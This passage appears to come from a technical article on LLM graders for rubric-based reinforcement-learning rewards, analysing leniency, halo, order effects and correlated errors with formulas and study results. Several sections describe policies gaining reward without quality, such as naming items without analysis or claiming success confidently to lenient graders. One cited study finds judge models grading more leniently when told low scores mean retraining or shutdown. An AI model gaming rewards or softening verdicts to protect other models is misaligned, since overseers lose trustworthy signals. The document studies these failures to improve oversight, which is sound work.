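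On a criterion that rewards something good, such as correct insulin temperatures, a lenient grader has a high false-positive rate, which is the share of responses not meeting the criterion that get a "met" verdict. A severe grader has a high false-negative rate, which is the share of responses meeting the criterion that get "not met". On a criterion that describes a fault, such as the luggage advice, a lenient grader has a high false-negative rate and a severe one a high false-positive rate, because missing the fault raises the reward.

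Two graders can be almost equally accurate but err in opposite directions. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recorded attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on a computer or phone. Human annotators had already labelled each attempt as a success or failure.

| Grader | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 12.8% | 19.1% |
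| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These rates determine what success rate each grader reports:

reported rate = (1 − FNR) × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. In the dataset, 43% of the attempts succeeded. The measured success rate would be 42% with Haiku as the grader and 56% with Gemini. If an agent's true success rate rose from 20% to 80%, the measured rate would rise from 26% to 67% with Haiku and from 40% to 82% with Gemini. Both graders would understate the improvement, and even Haiku, the stricter one, would overstate the initial success rate.

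Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this formula to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

The two error rates are estimated from responses that people have labelled. In one example, with error rates of 30% and 10%, about 200 labelled responses were enough to narrow the 95% confidence interval to 10 percentage points. The formula corrects the overall rate but can't identify which verdicts were wrong, so it can correct a report of overall progress but not the rewards for individual responses.

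Most of the graders in "OSReward" were lenient. Pooled across all 27, they accepted failed attempts three times as often as they rejected successful ones. They probably did so because they relied on the agent's own account, which makes a failure easy to miss when the agent confidently claims success. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the grader saw changed only 5–7%.

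High accuracy can hide leniency when few responses are bad. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' Python programs. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A grader with rates of 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate, while one that accepted everything would be about 92.5% accurate.

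Agreement figures also don't show whether a grader is lenient or severe. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked its training grader against human verdicts on 664 rubric items and reports 89.3% agreement and a Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of .76. The roughly 71 disagreements could all be false positives, or all false negatives, and still be consistent with both figures. A builder should therefore report the false positive and false negative rates separately.

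The prompt can also change the balance between the two errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 10 models grade answers to very hard questions, with the correct answer supplied. Accuracy was between 92.7% and 98.3% in every configuration. False positives made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt, but 52.4% with detailed instructions and examples. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether graders notice human-rights violations, the model Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm. Adding examples to the prompt reduced that to about five.

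### Why people are lenient, and whether models have the same reasons

Managers often inflate ratings deliberately. In *Behind the Mask* (1987), Longenecker, Sims and Gioia interviewed 60 executives, who described raising ratings to get someone a pay rise, avoid a confrontation or keep poor performance out of the written record. In *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (1997), Jawahar and Williams combined 22 studies and found that ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than those used for research or staff development. In *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (1990), Klimoski and Inks found that raters who expected to give feedback face to face moved their ratings towards the rated person's self-assessment.

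Most of these causes have no direct counterpart in an AI grader, which doesn't have to work with the policy afterwards or defend a low score in person. The exception is the purpose of the rating, which the prompt can state. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. Some prompts added that low-scoring models would be retrained or shut down, or that high-scoring ones would reach millions of users.

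On questions from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, these additions reduced "unsafe" verdicts by an average of about 2.7 percentage points. The largest fall, from 33.1% to 23.3%, occurred when a DeepSeek model judged subtly harmful responses. On a second benchmark, WildGuard, Gupta and colleagues' own results show an average fall of only about half a percentage point, and one of the three models became slightly stricter, although they describe the leniency as consistent.

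The graders may not have been responding to the consequences as a person would. The warning that high-scoring models would reach millions of users should have made them more careful, yet on HarmBench it had about the same effect as the threats of retraining and shutdown. The experiment also had no prompt with irrelevant text of the same length, so any extra text might have shifted the verdicts. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in the DeepSeek model's written reasoning, so reading a grader's explanations may not reveal this kind of leniency. The simplest precaution is to leave the purpose of the scores out of the grading prompt.

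A grader may also be lenient towards answers from related models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient grader in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, where it graded answers from another Gemini model. They suggest that it may have favoured a related model, but it may also be lenient in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was lenient when it judged agents from four model families.

Models could also learn rating habits from people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human annotators avoid extreme scores and that training on human preferences passes this habit on to the model. They did not test this idea. A test could compare a model's scores for the same drawings before and after preference training.

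## How grading errors change what is rewarded

A grading error affects training only if it changes how the responses in a group compare with one another, so the size of an error alone doesn't determine whether it matters. Except where a study is named, the results below are derived from a simple model of a grader, not from experiments.

### Halo as a change of weights

Let tₖ be the true score on criterion k, meaning the score that careful experts would give. A grader with halo gives this score instead:

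xₖ = (1 − λ)tₖ + λg

Here g is the grader's general impression of the response and λ is the strength of the halo. At λ = 0 the grader judges each criterion on its merits, and at λ = 1 it gives every criterion the same score. The impression depends on the response:

g = Σ vₖtₖ + uz

The weights vₖ describe how much each true score contributes to the impression. The feature z is something outside the rubric, such as polish or length, and u is its influence. The rubric's own weights wₖ sum to 1, and so do the vₖ. Multiplying each score by its rubric weight and adding them up gives the reward:

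r = Σ wₖxₖ = Σ [(1 − λ)wₖ + λvₖ] tₖ + λuz

The expression in square brackets is the effective weight of criterion k. If the criteria have the same weights in the impression as in the rubric (v = w) and nothing outside the rubric affects the impression (u = 0), the effective weights equal the rubric's weights. Halo then leaves the reward unchanged, even though most of the criterion scores are wrong. A halo index alone therefore can't show how much halo harms a summed reward, because the harm depends on what the impression is based on.

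If five criteria have equal weight, λ = 0.3 and the impression depends only on the first criterion, that criterion's effective weight is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, and each of the others has an effective weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A response that is one point better than another on the first criterion and one point worse on three others then gets a reward 0.02 higher (0.44 − 3 × 0.14), although its true average is 0.4 lower. If polish also affects the impression, with u = 0.5, its weight in the reward is λu = 0.15. A point of polish, which is not in the rubric, then raises the reward more than a point on any of the last four criteria.

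Halo is probably stronger on some criteria than on others. If λₖ is its strength on criterion k, the effective weight of that criterion becomes (1 − λₖ)wₖ + vₖ Σ λⱼwⱼ. A vague criterion with strong halo loses weight to the qualities that drive the grader's overall impression. To estimate effective weights, a builder can change one quality of a response by a known amount, as in the earlier test for halo, then divide the change in total reward by the change in that quality.

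### What the policy learns from the changed weights

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, derive how a small training step changes the average quality of a policy's responses. For an idealised update of size β:

change in average quality ≈ β × Cov(quality, reward)

The covariance is taken over the policy's current responses to a prompt. The same algebra works for any bounded property of a response, including its score on one criterion. If the five true scores are independent and have equal variance, each criterion improves in proportion to its effective weight, so the first improves about three times as fast as each of the others.

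The cost in overall quality depends on how the true scores go together. GRPO standardises rewards within a group, so the policy's initial gain in true average quality is proportional to the correlation between that average and the reward. An accurate grader would have a correlation of 1. For effective weights of .44 and four times .14, the correlation is:

| True correlation between any two criteria | Correlation of the reward with the true average |
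|---|---|
| .50 | .97 |
| .00 | .86 |
| −.20 | .56 |

Halo does little harm when responses that do well on one criterion also do well on the others. It does much more harm when the criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity often do, because the policy can then raise its reward by giving up one quality for another.

### Offsets that cancel and leniency that doesn't

An offset that is the same for every response cancels out because it shifts the group's mean by the same amount, even if the offset differs between criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also has no effect, provided the software adds no constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it. Uniform compression of the total reward is therefore harmless in standard GRPO, but not in Dr. GRPO, the variant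 that Motwani and colleagues used. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so compression makes the updates smaller.

The invented group below shows two kinds of leniency that don't cancel. The scale ends at 10.

| Grading of responses A, B, C and D | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5, 7, 8, 9 | −1.52, −0.17, +0.51, +1.18 |
| One point too high for all | 6, 8, 9, 10 | −1.52, −0.17, +0.51, +1.18 |
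| Three points too high for all, capped at 10 | 8, 10, 10, 10 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
| One point too high, but three for B | 6, 10, 9, 10 | −1.68, +0.76, +0.15, +0.76 |

In the third row, the scores have saturated, so the policy no longer learns that D is better than B. In the last row, the grader is especially lenient with B, perhaps because B is long or sounds confident. B's true score is below the group's average, but B ties with D for the highest advantage.

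When every response in a group gets the same verdict on a yes-or-no criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and doesn't affect how the responses compare. Yazdani and colleagues found that this happened to 52% to 80% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy. Many of those verdicts were presumably correct, since responses from one policy tend to succeed and fail at the same things. But a lenient grader that marks a criterion as met for every response also reduces its weight in that group to zero, even though the rubric still lists it.

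Compression of a single criterion also changes the weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as the grader's average score for responses that meet it, minus its average score for responses that don't. They show that a criterion with weight wₖ and gain Δₖ counts as wₖΔₖ. For a yes-or-no verdict, the gain follows from the two error rates:

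Δₖ = 1 − FNR − FPR

A criterion has a gain of 0.9 if its two error rates are both 5%. If the rates are 30% and 20%, the gain falls to 0.5, so the criterion counts for little more than half as much. Leniency by itself doesn't determine the gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash erred in opposite directions when they judged computer-using agents, but their error rates imply similar gains of 0.68 and 0.70.

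Rescaling each criterion so that all the gains are equal, the obvious remedy, made the rewards rank responses less reliably when Fan and colleagues tested it. They rescaled using true labels, which a builder wouldn't normally have during training. Their grader, Mistral-7B, scored each criterion by how much more likely it was to answer "yes" than "no". After rescaling, the share of groups in which responses that met more criteria always received higher rewards fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's random error.

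Unequal gains can also help by chance, when the better response meets the criteria with larger gains. The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues recommend limiting how far any one criterion can separate two responses, rather than equalising the gains. The simpler lesson for a builder is to rewrite or remove a criterion with a small gain, since rescaling can't supply information the grader didn't provide.

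### One criterion order for each group

Let d(o) be the amount that criterion order o adds to a response's reward. If every response in a group has the same order, d(o) is a constant and cancels. If each response gets a new random order, the difference between two rewards contains an extra term:

rᵢ − rⱼ = (true difference) + d(oᵢ) − d(oⱼ)

In the invented audit of the insulin rubric, cooling averaged 6.3 in the second order and 5.5 in the third. Two equally good responses, one graded in each order, would differ by 0.8 points on cooling, or by 0.2 points in the reward if cooling has a quarter of the weight. If the group contained only those two responses and their rewards differed in no other way, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1.

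The one exception is when all the criteria have equal weights and a given position shifts every criterion's score by the same amount. Any order then produces the same total, because each position occurs once. Real graders don't meet the second condition. The position effects Xu and colleagues measured differed in direction from one criterion to another.

When the order is randomized, order effects do less harm than halo of similar size, because the errors they cause are unrelated to quality. These errors don't change the covariance between quality and reward, so they slow learning without changing what the policy learns. If they have the same standard deviation as the true rewards in a group, the correlation between reward and quality falls to about .71.

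Carry-over persists even when all responses in a group are graded in the same criterion order. Suppose four criteria have equal weights, and when one score differs from its average, the next score shifts in the same direction by a quarter of that difference. The first score then affects the second directly and the later ones indirectly, so its effective weight is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + 0.25³ ≈ 1.33 times that of the last. If the builder draws a new order for each group and uses it for every response in that group, no criterion is always last and comparisons within the group remain fair.

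### Why ten criteria can be worth fewer than three

Halo weakens Bhattarai and colleagues' argument that errors average out across criteria, because it makes the errors correlated.

The size of the problem follows from the variance of an average. With K equally weighted criteria, let each error have variance σ² and let any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and dividing by K² gives:

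variance of the average error = σ² [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

For ten criteria whose errors correlate at ρ = .3, the variance of the average error is 0.37σ², compared with 0.10σ² if the errors were independent. The average is therefore only as precise as one over K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] = 10/3.7 ≈ 2.7 independent criteria. Using a hundred criteria would raise this number only to about 3.3, and it can never exceed 1/ρ.

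Researchers have applied the same formula to panels of graders. *SynthAVE* (2026) had 21 grader configurations label online shopping products and found an average error correlation of .36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders were worth 2.18 votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were worth 3.51. These correlations are between graders, so they don't show what ρ to expect between the criteria one grader scores in a rubric. But they show that averaging many judgments can remove much less error than the number of judgments suggests.

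The ρ in the formula is the correlation between *errors*, not between scores. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that five rubric criteria correlated so strongly across 210 attempts that they probably measured two or three underlying factors. Some of that correlation is likely to be true halo, which doesn't make a reward less accurate. To estimate ρ, the builder needs reference scores to subtract from the grader's scores, and then correlates the differences across criteria.

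Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, connect correlated errors to wrong rankings. Their result is an upper limit on the probability that a rubric prefers the worse of two responses:

P(wrong) ≤ exp[−½ (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)]

The vector μ contains each criterion's average tendency to favour the better response, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the errors. If there are ten equally weighted criteria and each one's average tendency is as large as the standard deviation of its error, the error rate is at most 0.7% when the errors are independent and at most 26% when they have a correlation of ρ = .3. The actual error rate could be far below either limit.

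Shen and colleagues reduce the weights of criteria that duplicate one another, using a covariance matrix estimated from unlabelled responses. This raised the accuracy of two graders by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points over equal weights on two sets of response pairs. It beat weights chosen by a language model by about one point, which is three or four pairs on the smaller set of 350. Because the method uses the covariance of the scores, it also lowers the weights of criteria that agree for good reason.

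Reweighting can't remove a general impression that affects all the criteria equally. If all the errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation, reweighting gives every criterion the same weight. It helps when some criteria overlap more than others, for example when three of ten are about clarity.

### Gates and all-or-nothing scoring

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious failure with easy points, so builders sometimes replace it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this problem by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Under a weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about a point, so the deletion had no clear effect.

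The paper's alternative puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording changed the reward for naming an item from +7.3 to −0.3. The penalty for deleting the key advice stayed at 0.8. It reached 2.2 only in a version that also rewrote each group and added a condition that cancels the group's credit. Training on the weighted sum had reduced appropriateness, and grouping recovered about a third of that loss.

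A gate makes the whole reward depend on certain criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the content reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and all positive criteria.

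Halo that does no harm in a weighted sum can change whether a response passes a gate. Suppose there are five equally weighted criteria, one of them essential, the grader's impression equals the true average, and λ = 0.3. A response with true scores of 0.9 on four criteria and 0.4 on the essential one has an average of 0.8. Halo raises its essential score to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, which passes the gate, so the response gets 0.8 when it should get zero. Another response has true scores of 0.55 on the essential criterion and 0.2 on the rest. Halo lowers its essential score to 0.47, so it gets zero when it should get 0.27. A constant offset can also change the result at a gate, as it can at a pass mark.

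All-or-nothing groups have a related weakness. If a response fails both criteria in a group and the grader wrongly passes each one with probability p, the chance that the group passes is:

P(both passed) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If a response fails two criteria and the grader has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it on each, independent errors let it pass both 4% of the time. This rises to 8.8% when the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 20% when they are perfectly correlated, so the second criterion then adds no protection. Correlated errors also make a response that meets both criteria more likely to pass, so they don't always lower accuracy. But the policy's incentive to satisfy hard criteria depends on how often it can get credit without doing so.

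In "Scoring Higher, Answering Worse", the full version of the method has the grader return one verdict for each group of criteria, so there is no record of which criterion failed. Builders who use such groups should still grade the criteria separately on a sample of responses. They should look most closely at strong responses that fail one essential criterion, because halo is most likely to make the grader pass those.

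### Criterion dilution

Motwani and colleagues give a theoretical reason to judge criteria one at a time. They compare a grader that decides which of two responses is better on one criterion with a grader that gives an overall preference. Their measure is Fisher information, which describes how precisely one comparison can reveal the difference in quality on the chosen criterion. If that criterion has weight α in the overall preference and both comparisons are close to even, the ratio is:

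information from overall preference / information from single-criterion preference ≈ α²

For K equal criteria, the ratio is 1/K², or 1/25 with five criteria. They call this criterion dilution.

Halo can be seen as partial dilution. In the model above, the true score tₖ enters its own criterion score with coefficient 1 − λ + λvₖ. If λ = 0.3 and the impression weights five criteria equally (vₖ = 0.2), the coefficient is 0.76. With the other qualities and the noise held fixed, the score then carries 0.76² ≈ 58% as much information about tₖ as it would without halo. At λ = 1, this falls to 0.2² = 4%, the same 1/25 as in criterion dilution.

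Despite dilution, an overall rating does not always make a worse reward. It carries some information about every criterion, though little about any one, and Gunjal and colleagues' best policy came from overall ratings. Even when criteria are graded separately, a weighted sum merges them before the policy receives the reward. To address this, Motwani and colleagues introduce criteria one at a time and give the newest criterion half of the total weight, so that changes in its score stand out.

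### Item-response rewards

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a model from educational testing, related to the one that Sunkavalli used to measure halo. They treat each verdict as evidence about a single underlying quality q:

P(criterion j is met) = Φ[aⱼ(q − bⱼ)]

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality q at which a response has an even chance of meeting criterion j, and the discrimination aⱼ is how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the most probable value of q given all the verdicts and a normal prior on q.

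Meeting a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality than meeting an easy one, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can get different rewards. In a test with equal discriminations, the model separated 83% of such pairs on a medical dataset and 39% on a scientific one. Criteria that get the same verdict for every response can also affect the advantages, although they would cancel in a weighted sum.

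The model assumes that verdicts are independent once q is known. Halo breaks this assumption because the grader's general impression affects the verdicts on many criteria at once. This is hard to detect because q has the same effect, so the estimate of q includes the impression. Criteria whose verdicts closely follow the impression will also appear to discriminate well, which gives them more influence over the reward.

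Yazdani and colleagues checked the assumption and found that q explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. The rest was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. The check is useful for finding duplicate criteria, but it can't rule out halo.

A second experiment by Yazdani and colleagues shows which errors the model can correct. They corrupted verdicts in several ways, estimated the difficulties and discriminations from the corrupted verdicts themselves, and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from clean verdicts. The table compares the item-response reward with the plain share of criteria met.

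| Corrupted verdicts | Difference in similarity (percentage points) | Settings where the item-response reward was clearly better | Settings where it was clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors on 30% of criteria | +5.1 | 19 | 0 |
| Leniency on all criteria | +0.7 | 15 | 0 |
| Random errors on all criteria | −0.8 | 0 | 17 |
| Leniency towards longer responses | −1.2 | 0 | 19 |

The item-response reward did best when the errors were confined to certain criteria, because it could learn to weight those criteria less. It did worst when the grader favoured longer responses, which raises many verdicts for the same response, as halo does. The loss was small, but a formula that uses only the verdicts cannot distinguish a response that is good on many criteria from one that made a good overall impression on the grader.

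## Grading criteria together or in separate calls

Textbooks on performance appraisal have long advised raters to score everyone on one quality before starting the next. A manager would rate every worker's punctuality before rating anyone's teamwork, so that a worker's punctuality score is less likely to influence their teamwork score. Grading each criterion in a separate call goes further, because the AI grader starts each call with no record of the other scores.

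The advice doesn't guarantee independent scores, since a rater who returns to the same worker may recall the same impression. Kim's essay raters saw only one criterion at a time, and their scores on different criteria still correlated strongly, although they scored each essay on every criterion before starting the next. Developers who grade criteria separately because of research on human halo, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did, are relying on evidence that halo exists, not evidence that separate grading makes scores more accurate.

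Having an AI grader score each criterion in a separate call halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay scores. Anyone building a reward signal also needs to know whether separate verdicts are more accurate, whether they train a better policy, and whether the benefit justifies the extra calls.

### How other criteria change a verdict

If a grader judged each criterion on its own merits, its verdict on criterion r would be the same whatever other criteria were in the prompt:

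verdict on r, given list R = verdict on r, given list R′

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls any departure from this rule rubric interference, and tests for it in four ways:

- Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion graded alone with the verdict on it in the full list.
- Subsetting compares a shorter list with a longer one that contains it.
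- Reordering shuffles the list.
- Noise injection adds criteria written for unrelated conversations.

The researchers tested three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets. HealthBench has yes-or-no criteria, ResearchQA scores answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, and FLASK scores three general skills from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of Qwen3-32B's verdicts changed.

| Change to the list | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
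|---|---|---|---|
| From one criterion to the full list | 11.3% | 28.0% | 29.9% |
| New order | 10.0% | 26.0% | 29.7% |
| Irrelevant criteria added | 10.8% | 27.4% | 30.6% |

On HealthBench, the separate and joint verdicts agreed on every criterion for only 36% of the samples. The test set was a tenth of 500 samples, so this is about 18 out of 50. The figure is low partly because a sample counts as a mismatch if even one verdict changes. If each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all of them will match 38% of the time with eight criteria and 34% with nine.

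The same arithmetic explains most of the apparent growth in interference with longer lists on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B's rate of full agreement fell from 79.6% with two criteria to 35.0% with eight, but its agreement on each criterion fell only from 89.5% to 88.4%. On ResearchQA, the interference itself grew, with the average difference between a criterion's separate and joint scores rising from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

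In the table, all three changes altered about the same share of verdicts within each dataset. This suggests that some of the interference comes from graders being sensitive to any change in the prompt, rather than from one criterion influencing another. The researchers found at least 98% agreement between repeated gradings, but this is expected because their graders always picked the most likely token. A better control would reword the instructions without changing the rubric. When Xie and Alanwar did this, up to 8.4% of decisions changed.

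The study also examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. In ten joint gradings, Qwen3-14B gave 16.8% of its attention to its explanation for the first criterion while writing its explanation for the second. The first judgment could have affected the second this way, but attention weights alone don't prove that it did.

### Training a grader to ignore the other criteria

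The researchers then trained graders to give the same verdicts jointly as they gave separately. Their method, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), needs no human labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. The grader explains and scores all the criteria in one reply.
2. Software splits the reply into one explanation per criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the grader, called the teacher, reads each explanation with only that criterion in its prompt and calculates how probable each token is.
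4. The update moves the grader's token probabilities, calculated with every criterion in the prompt, towards the teacher's.

The quantity that training minimises has two parts:

loss = D(grader with all criteria, teacher with one criterion) + 0.4 × D(grader with all criteria, teacher with all criteria)

D measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are. The first part covers the explanations, and the second covers the verdicts and the formatting. Without the second part, the grader soon stopped producing readable replies. SARA therefore changes a verdict only by changing the explanation that leads up to it.

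The table gives the percentage of samples on which all the separate and joint verdicts agreed, before and after training.

| Grader | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 18 | 12 → 34 | 24 → 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 → 34 | 22 → 59 | 41 → 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 → 38 | 23 → 52 | 41 → 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 → 36 | 25 → 42 | 41 → 59 |

Some of the improvement carried over to new material. After Qwen3-14B was trained only on ResearchQA, its agreement on individual FLASK scores rose from 72% to 82%, and its attention to other criteria's explanations fell by about two thirds.

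Simply fine-tuning the grader on its own verdicts from separate calls, joined into one reply, made it about as consistent as SARA did, but changed its separate verdicts more. They matched the original model's 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% after SARA.

Consistency with the separate verdicts is only useful if those verdicts are right. The researchers compared the graders' verdicts on HealthBench with GPT-4.1's and concluded that SARA did not reduce quality. Agreement with GPT-4.1 rose for three of the four joint graders, but for Qwen3-8B it fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Before training, Qwen3-8B's separate verdicts had agreed with GPT-4.1 only 72.9% of the time, so SARA may have taught it to copy the worse verdicts. However, Llama's separate verdicts were also worse than its joint ones, and its joint verdicts still improved.

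SARA requires a grader whose weights the builder can train, and it makes the grader's replies longer. Qwen3-8B's replies grew from 405 to 611 tokens on HealthBench, which reduces how much joint grading saves. SARA also works less well on models that reason before they reply, because their reasoning about different criteria is hard to separate. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B's full agreement on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%.

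### Whether separate verdicts are more accurate

A better test of accuracy uses human labels, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran one in September 2026 with three inexpensive commercial graders. Each grader judged 1,021 essays, answers and dialogues from seven public benchmarks, first with one call per criterion and then with one call for the whole rubric. This produced 5,003 verdicts per method. The study also repeated the joint grading on about a tenth of the items to measure how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

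| Grader | Change in accuracy with joint grading (percentage points) | Same, without the ELLIPSE essays | Verdicts that differed between separate and joint grading | Verdicts that differed between two joint gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Joint grading was no less accurate overall than separate grading. Across nine sets of material, only four of the 27 comparisons between the two methods showed a clear difference. With joint grading, Luna and Gemini each gained about six points on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, but Luna lost 5.3 points on a set of long answers to everyday questions and Gemini lost 4.5 on the HelpSteer2 responses.

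The gains on ELLIPSE probably came from less severe grading. Both graders scored those essays far too low, and joint grading reduced Luna's offset from −1.28 levels to −1.05 and Gemini's from −0.77 to −0.67. A builder could get much of the same benefit by correcting the offset.

Chance can explain about half of the changed verdicts, since repeating the joint grading also changed many. On the items graded twice, switching between joint and separate grading changed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than repeating the joint grading did. The separate and joint runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain part of that difference.

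Joint grading works less well with small graders. Zhang and colleagues treated the majority verdict of three larger models as correct and found that joint grading lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, with a greater loss for Qwen2.5-3B than for GPT-OSS-20B. The smaller grader was more lenient in joint calls, so it passed more of the criteria that responses met but also more of those they didn't meet. Its explanations also matched its verdicts less often.

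These accuracy figures don't measure whether the errors on different criteria became more correlated, so joint grading could match separate calls in accuracy on every criterion and still give a noisier reward.

### What separate calls leave behind

Even in separate calls, a general impression of the response can affect every verdict. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of responses to questions about images. Nine doctoral students compared the responses on one criterion at a time, and the researchers mostly kept pairs where different criteria favoured different responses. For example, one response might be more complete while the other made fewer factual errors. The researchers then had 25 models judge the pairs, also on one criterion at a time.

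One of their measures, trade-off sensitivity, uses only the pairs for which humans prefer different responses on different criteria. It is the share of those pairs for which a grader also does so, whether or not its choices match the human ones.

On open-ended questions, the best score was 66.5%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most accurate grader, o4-mini, was right on 69.7% of individual criteria and had a sensitivity of 64.6%. These questions had a little over three criteria on average. With three criteria, a grader that was right 70% of the time and made independent errors would pick the same response throughout in only 21% of cases:

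(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.21

Its sensitivity would therefore be about 79%, and even a coin toss for each criterion would give 75%. The shortfall suggests that a preference for one response affected the verdicts on several criteria, even in separate calls.

A general impression could explain the shortfall, but so could a habit of choosing whichever response comes first. The shortfall also didn't appear on reasoning problems, where GPT-4o reached 84.4%. The graders date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but a builder can apply the same test to any grader. It requires only pairs of responses on which people prefer one for some criteria and the other for the rest.

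### What the policy learns from each

Zhang and colleagues also trained their two small policies with both kinds of grading. They trained each policy with both the 3B and the 20B grader, on medical or scientific questions with eight responses per question. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the results on four test sets.

Joint grading produced more groups in which all eight responses received the same reward and so provided no training signal.

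| Policy | Grader | Groups with equal rewards, medicine (separate → joint) | Groups with equal rewards, science (separate → joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 7.3% → 8.3% | 4.7% → 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 4.4% → 5.2% | 6.4% → 6.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.4% → 10.4% | 2.6% → 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 6.2% → 6.9% | 4.3% → 7.6% |

The jump in science for the 3B grader probably reflects its leniency, since marking nearly every criterion as met leaves little difference between responses.

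The effect on the finished policies was modest. Separate grading gave the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, by up to 3.9 points out of 100, and joint grading did so in the other 6, by at most 0.6 points. Overall, separate grading's average advantage was about 1.2 points with the 3B grader and 0.4 with the 20B grader, and many of the individual differences were within the spread between repeated runs. Even the policy that lost a third of its science groups to ties scored only 2.2 points lower on new questions from the same dataset.

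When the policy and grader both had 7 billion parameters, each method won two of the four comparisons. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are weaker evidence than the averages over repeated runs.

The choice of grader mattered about as much as the choice between joint and separate grading. Joint grading with the 20B model produced a better policy than separate grading with the 3B model in six of eight comparisons. A builder who can't afford both a strong grader and separate calls should therefore try the strong grader with joint calls first.

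### One score for the whole list

Some of the best results for reading the whole rubric at once come from graders that return no scores for individual criteria. Gunjal and colleagues' most successful reward was a single overall rating, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar advantage in medicine. That study trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with several rewards based on the same criteria. It measured coverage, the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on but that were not used in training.

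| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criterion scores | 26.0 | 32.1 |
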